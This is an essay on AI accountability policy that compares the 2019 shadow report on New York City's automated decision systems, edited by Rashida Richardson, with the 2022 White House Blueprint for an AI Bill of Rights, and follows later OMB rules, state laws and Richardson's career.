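Richardson's CV lists an essay she wrote with Amba Kak, "Artificial Intelligence Policies Must Focus on Impact and Accountability", dated 1 May 2020. *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), a longer work published five months earlier, shows what accountability would require in practice. Richardson edited it from the recommendations of 26 contributors, including Kak, on New York City's use of automated decision systems. It is a "shadow report", in which groups outside government examine a subject that the government is also reporting on.

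In January 2018 New York City became the first US jurisdiction to create a task force on automated decision systems by law. The original bill would have made city agencies publish their source code, but the City Council dropped that requirement and set up the task force instead. Its members repeatedly asked which systems the city used. Many agencies resisted, or gave selective information about a single system.

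Before the Blueprint, Richardson had seen a government study automated systems at length and produce a nonbinding document, the official report of the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019). The mayor responded to the report by creating the post of algorithms management and policy officer. In Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019), Richardson dismissed this as an effort by the mayor and the city "to seem like they did something".

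The table compares the shadow report's main demands with what OSTP recommended three years later.

| Issue | Shadow report (2019) | Blueprint (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Before an agency buys or builds a system, with public comment and a published final version | Independent evaluation and a plain-language assessment, public "whenever possible" |
| Explanation of a decision | On request, within 20 days, or five business days for critical matters such as public benefits | With the decision or soon after |
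| Harmful system | Stop at once if a comparable manual process exists; otherwise announce a redesign | Reduce the harm, and consider withdrawing the system |
| Trade secrets | Do not buy from a vendor that refuses to waive them | They may prevent publication; oversight bodies should then get the information |
| Police systems | A public list, racial-equity assessments, and no contracts that restrict audits | Notice and consultation may be limited |
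| Right to sue | A new city law to create one | None |
| Enforcement | A permanent independent city body | None |

Many people contributed to the shadow report, so it does not reflect Richardson's views alone. Alondra Nelson, who later led the work on the Blueprint, endorsed the report as an individual. She may not have agreed with every line, but she presumably knew of these stronger proposals.

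The two documents also had different audiences. A city can give orders to its own agencies, and the shadow report deals with companies mainly as sellers to those agencies. OSTP was writing for companies and governments across the country and had no such authority over them. This lack of authority explains why the Blueprint has no enforcement body, but not why its recommendations on secrecy and policing are weaker, since stricter recommendations would not have been legally binding either.

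### Testing, appeal and the decision not to deploy

The Blueprint comes closest to her standard on outside evaluation. OSTP wants researchers, journalists, inspectors general and auditors to have access to systems and samples of their data, and says an organization should not be able to withdraw that access without a reasonable and verified justification. OSTP also says the organization should give responsibility for a system to people senior enough to take it out of use quickly.

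OSTP is arguably stricter than the shadow report on explanations. Richardson's contributors wanted agencies to answer requests within a deadline, so a person would have to know that software was involved and ask. OSTP expects the explanation to come without a request. The shadow report has more on what happens next. An agency would have to publish how many decisions each system was involved in, how many people asked for an explanation, how many then challenged the result, and how those challenges ended. OSTP also wants public reporting on the outcomes of human review, but again only "whenever possible".

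The larger difference is over whether to use a system at all. OSTP expects organizations not to use a system with unintended safety violations until they can mitigate the risk, but for most other harms it lets them weigh the evidence and decide for themselves.

The shadow report more often puts the burden on the agency. An agency could not use a system that disproportionately affected a protected group without publicly explaining why the system was necessary and why no less discriminatory alternative existed. The report offers this as an example of a general standard for each agency to adapt.

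They also wanted the city's budget office to ask why an agency preferred software to spending the money on services. Their example was child welfare, where one study had associated modest increases in mothers' child support income with a roughly 10 percent drop in maltreatment. An agency considering software to predict which children are at risk would have to compare it with that kind of help. A tool could pass OSTP's narrower comparison with existing procedures by predicting better than caseworkers do, even if the money would be better spent helping the families.

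### Trade secrets

The shadow report's position on trade secrets came from experience with vendors. In written comments to the city's task force, which supplemented Richardson's oral comments, the AI Now Institute (2019) argued that many vendors obstruct scrutiny with broad proprietary claims, often without evidence that a legitimate inspection would put them at a competitive disadvantage. The shadow report therefore recommended that agencies make vendors waive such claims or buy elsewhere. According to Nonprofit Quarterly, Richardson wanted the city to use its enormous purchasing power as leverage.

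OSTP accepted intellectual property as a reason to limit evaluators' access and to limit publication. In those cases, it recommended giving the information to oversight bodies and to officers responsible for privacy, civil liberties or ethics. This is a safeguard if the officers are independent and have enough staff, but it does not help a person who needs the information to contest a decision.

One of the Blueprint's own examples, a 2019 Idaho law on pretrial risk assessments, goes further. Courts use these assessments when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. The law requires all records used to build or validate such a tool to be open to public inspection, and it bars anyone from using a trade secret to keep evidence from a party in a criminal case. OSTP therefore knew of a working rule close to the one Richardson's contributors wanted, but included it only as an illustration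 and did not make it a general expectation.

### Police and national security

New York City exempted law enforcement's investigative tools from its oversight of algorithms, as Human Rights Watch (2019) pointed out when the shadow report appeared. These tools posed the greatest risks to liberty. One was Patternizr, which New York police had designed to identify patterns of criminal activity. Richardson's contributors wanted the police department to list every automated system it used or planned to use, with a simple description of how each one worked.

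The Blueprint covers police systems, but its legal disclaimer removes much of the pressure on the agencies that use them. According to OSTP, the principles do not limit government agencies' lawful activities, including law enforcement, national security and intelligence. Notice may be inappropriate if it would reveal sources or methods, and consultation on police systems may have to be confidential or limited. Agencies may also protect rights through "alternate mechanisms". For national security and defense, OSTP defers to separate policies, which the Blueprint can inform "where feasible".

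OSTP's exception is partly defensible, because police who told a suspect that software had flagged him could ruin an investigation. OSTP also notes that agencies remain subject to the courts and to existing privacy and civil liberties oversight even where the principles do not fully apply. But a department can publicly list the systems it uses, including facial recognition, without naming anyone it is looking for, so the need to protect investigations does not justify an exception as broad as OSTP's.

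Like the Blueprint, the shadow report allowed some secrecy. It allowed "no exceptions" to the city's public list of systems, but an agency could withhold details for legal or security reasons. The agency would have to justify the omission in detail to the City Council and the comptroller, who would hold hearings every year. Elected officials outside the agency would therefore review each refusal, whereas OSTP did not specify who would.

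### What the disclaimer means for a person who is harmed

According to its disclaimer, the Blueprint is non-binding and is not US government policy. It does not change the interpretation of existing law, and it creates no right enforceable in court against the government or anyone else. OSTP took no position on pending bills at any level of government, although it acknowledged that some of the Blueprint's protections would need new laws.

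Suppose a city agency uses software to set disabled residents' hours of home care, and an error cuts one woman's hours in half. Under the Blueprint, the agency should tell her about the software, explain the cut, and have a person correct the error. If it refuses, she cannot sue for breach of the Blueprint and would have to rely on existing law. That may be enough, as it was for the people in Idaho whose Medicaid cuts a court found unconstitutional, but she would need a lawyer and a legal theory that fits her case.

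Under the shadow report's proposals, a person injured by an agency's use of an automated system could sue over that injury. The independent city body could also act against the agency for breaking the rules, whether or not the person sued. The Blueprint most clearly fails to meet Richardson's standard on these two points.

Among OSTP's defenders, the Center for American Progress praised the Blueprint for going beyond principles to show how laws, policies and other measures could put them into effect. The center later employed Nelson, so it is not a neutral judge, but the Technical Companion does contain far more practical detail than most statements of AI ethics. Someone drafting a law or a purchasing contract could copy much of it. Whether this defense is good enough depends on whether anyone with the power to impose rules used that material.

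### Objections about burden, uneven action and catastrophic risk

A business could object that the Blueprint asks too much, since consultation, testing for disparities, independent evaluation and regular reports all cost money, and a small company may find them harder to afford than a large one. Supporters usually reply that the Blueprint imposes no legal burden, but this is not fully convincing if they hope legislators will adopt it. OSTP's call for proportionate measures is a better answer.

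Richardson's contributors would limit the work more precisely, by letting agencies exclude minor tools, such as short-lived Excel formulas that did not inform significant policy decisions. Agencies would have to list and explain each exclusion, and the public could challenge it. This would spare agencies pointless assessments without letting them hide an important system by calling it minor.

In November 2022, Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution judged that federal agencies were making uneven progress on algorithmic protections. Uneven progress matters more for the Blueprint than it would for a law, because without a common legal duty, a person's protection depends on which agency is involved.

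The Blueprint also says little about catastrophic risks, such as an advanced AI system escaping human control. That is a serious omission if one expects a general charter for AI, but not a failure by Richardson's standard, since the shadow report was also about decisions that affect people's benefits, schooling, housing and liberty. Some of the same tools, such as independent evaluation and the power to withdraw a system, would help against both kinds of risk.

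### What became binding

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI allowed parts of the Blueprint to become binding policy. It directed OMB to set minimum practices for federal uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety, and named the Blueprint as one source for them. These practices included public consultation, notice, measures against algorithmic discrimination, and human review of adverse decisions.

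Even then, *Don't Let Governments Buy AI Systems That Ignore Human Rights* (Hickok and Hu, 2024) described a "chasm" between making a good list and putting it into practice. OMB closed part of that gap in March 2024 with a memorandum that gave most agencies until December to adopt the practices or stop using the systems concerned. An agency also had to stop using a system if it found discrimination it could not adequately reduce. This was much closer to the shadow report than the Blueprint had been, because agencies now faced a deadline and a consequence for missing it.

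OMB's memorandum turned OSTP's advice into duties, but only for federal agencies. It excluded national security systems and let an agency's chief AI officer waive individual practices. It also gave people no general right to sue, so those outside government still could not enforce the duties.

President Trump revoked the executive order on his first day in office in January 2025, and OMB replaced the memorandum that April. For "high-impact" AI, the new memorandum still required testing before use, impact assessments, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. It dropped the separate duties to assess equity and reduce algorithmic discrimination, which were the part closest to Richardson's work, although impact assessments still had to consider civil rights.

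Some states went further than either OMB memorandum by regulating private companies. In 2024, for example, Colorado passed a law requiring developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", the term OSTP had used. As passed, only the state's attorney general could enforce the law, so it did not meet the shadow report's demand for a right to sue. Legislators postponed it in 2025, before it took effect.

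### Richardson since leaving OSTP

Richardson's later jobs brought her closer to the people who make and enforce such rules. At the Federal Trade Commission, according to her CV, she worked on rulemaking and on finding leads for investigations. At Mastercard, she reviewed its AI products, negotiated AI contract terms, and helped write its internal governance policies. She left in December 2025.

Richardson has continued to speak publicly about AI. Her CV lists a German Marshall Fund panel on AI governance and accountability in June 2023 and a TechCrunch interview on 20 February 2024. None of the listed talks, interviews and articles has the Blueprint in its title, and the lists do not show whether she thinks the Blueprint met her standard. They are selective, so she may have commented on it elsewhere.

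In March 2026 she became senior advisor for technology and innovation in the New York City Mayor's Office, joining the government that the shadow report had criticized. McDonough (2026) reported in *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* that Mayor Zohran Mamdani avoids AI personally and faces calls both to expand the city's use of advanced technology and to limit it.

In August 2026 the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, found that the city had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023 on governing its use of AI (McDonough, 2026, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*). Richardson had been in her post for about five months, so the finding is little evidence about her own work there. Unlike OSTP, the mayor can give binding orders to many of the agencies that use these systems, and could adopt some of the shadow report's proposals without a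 new law.
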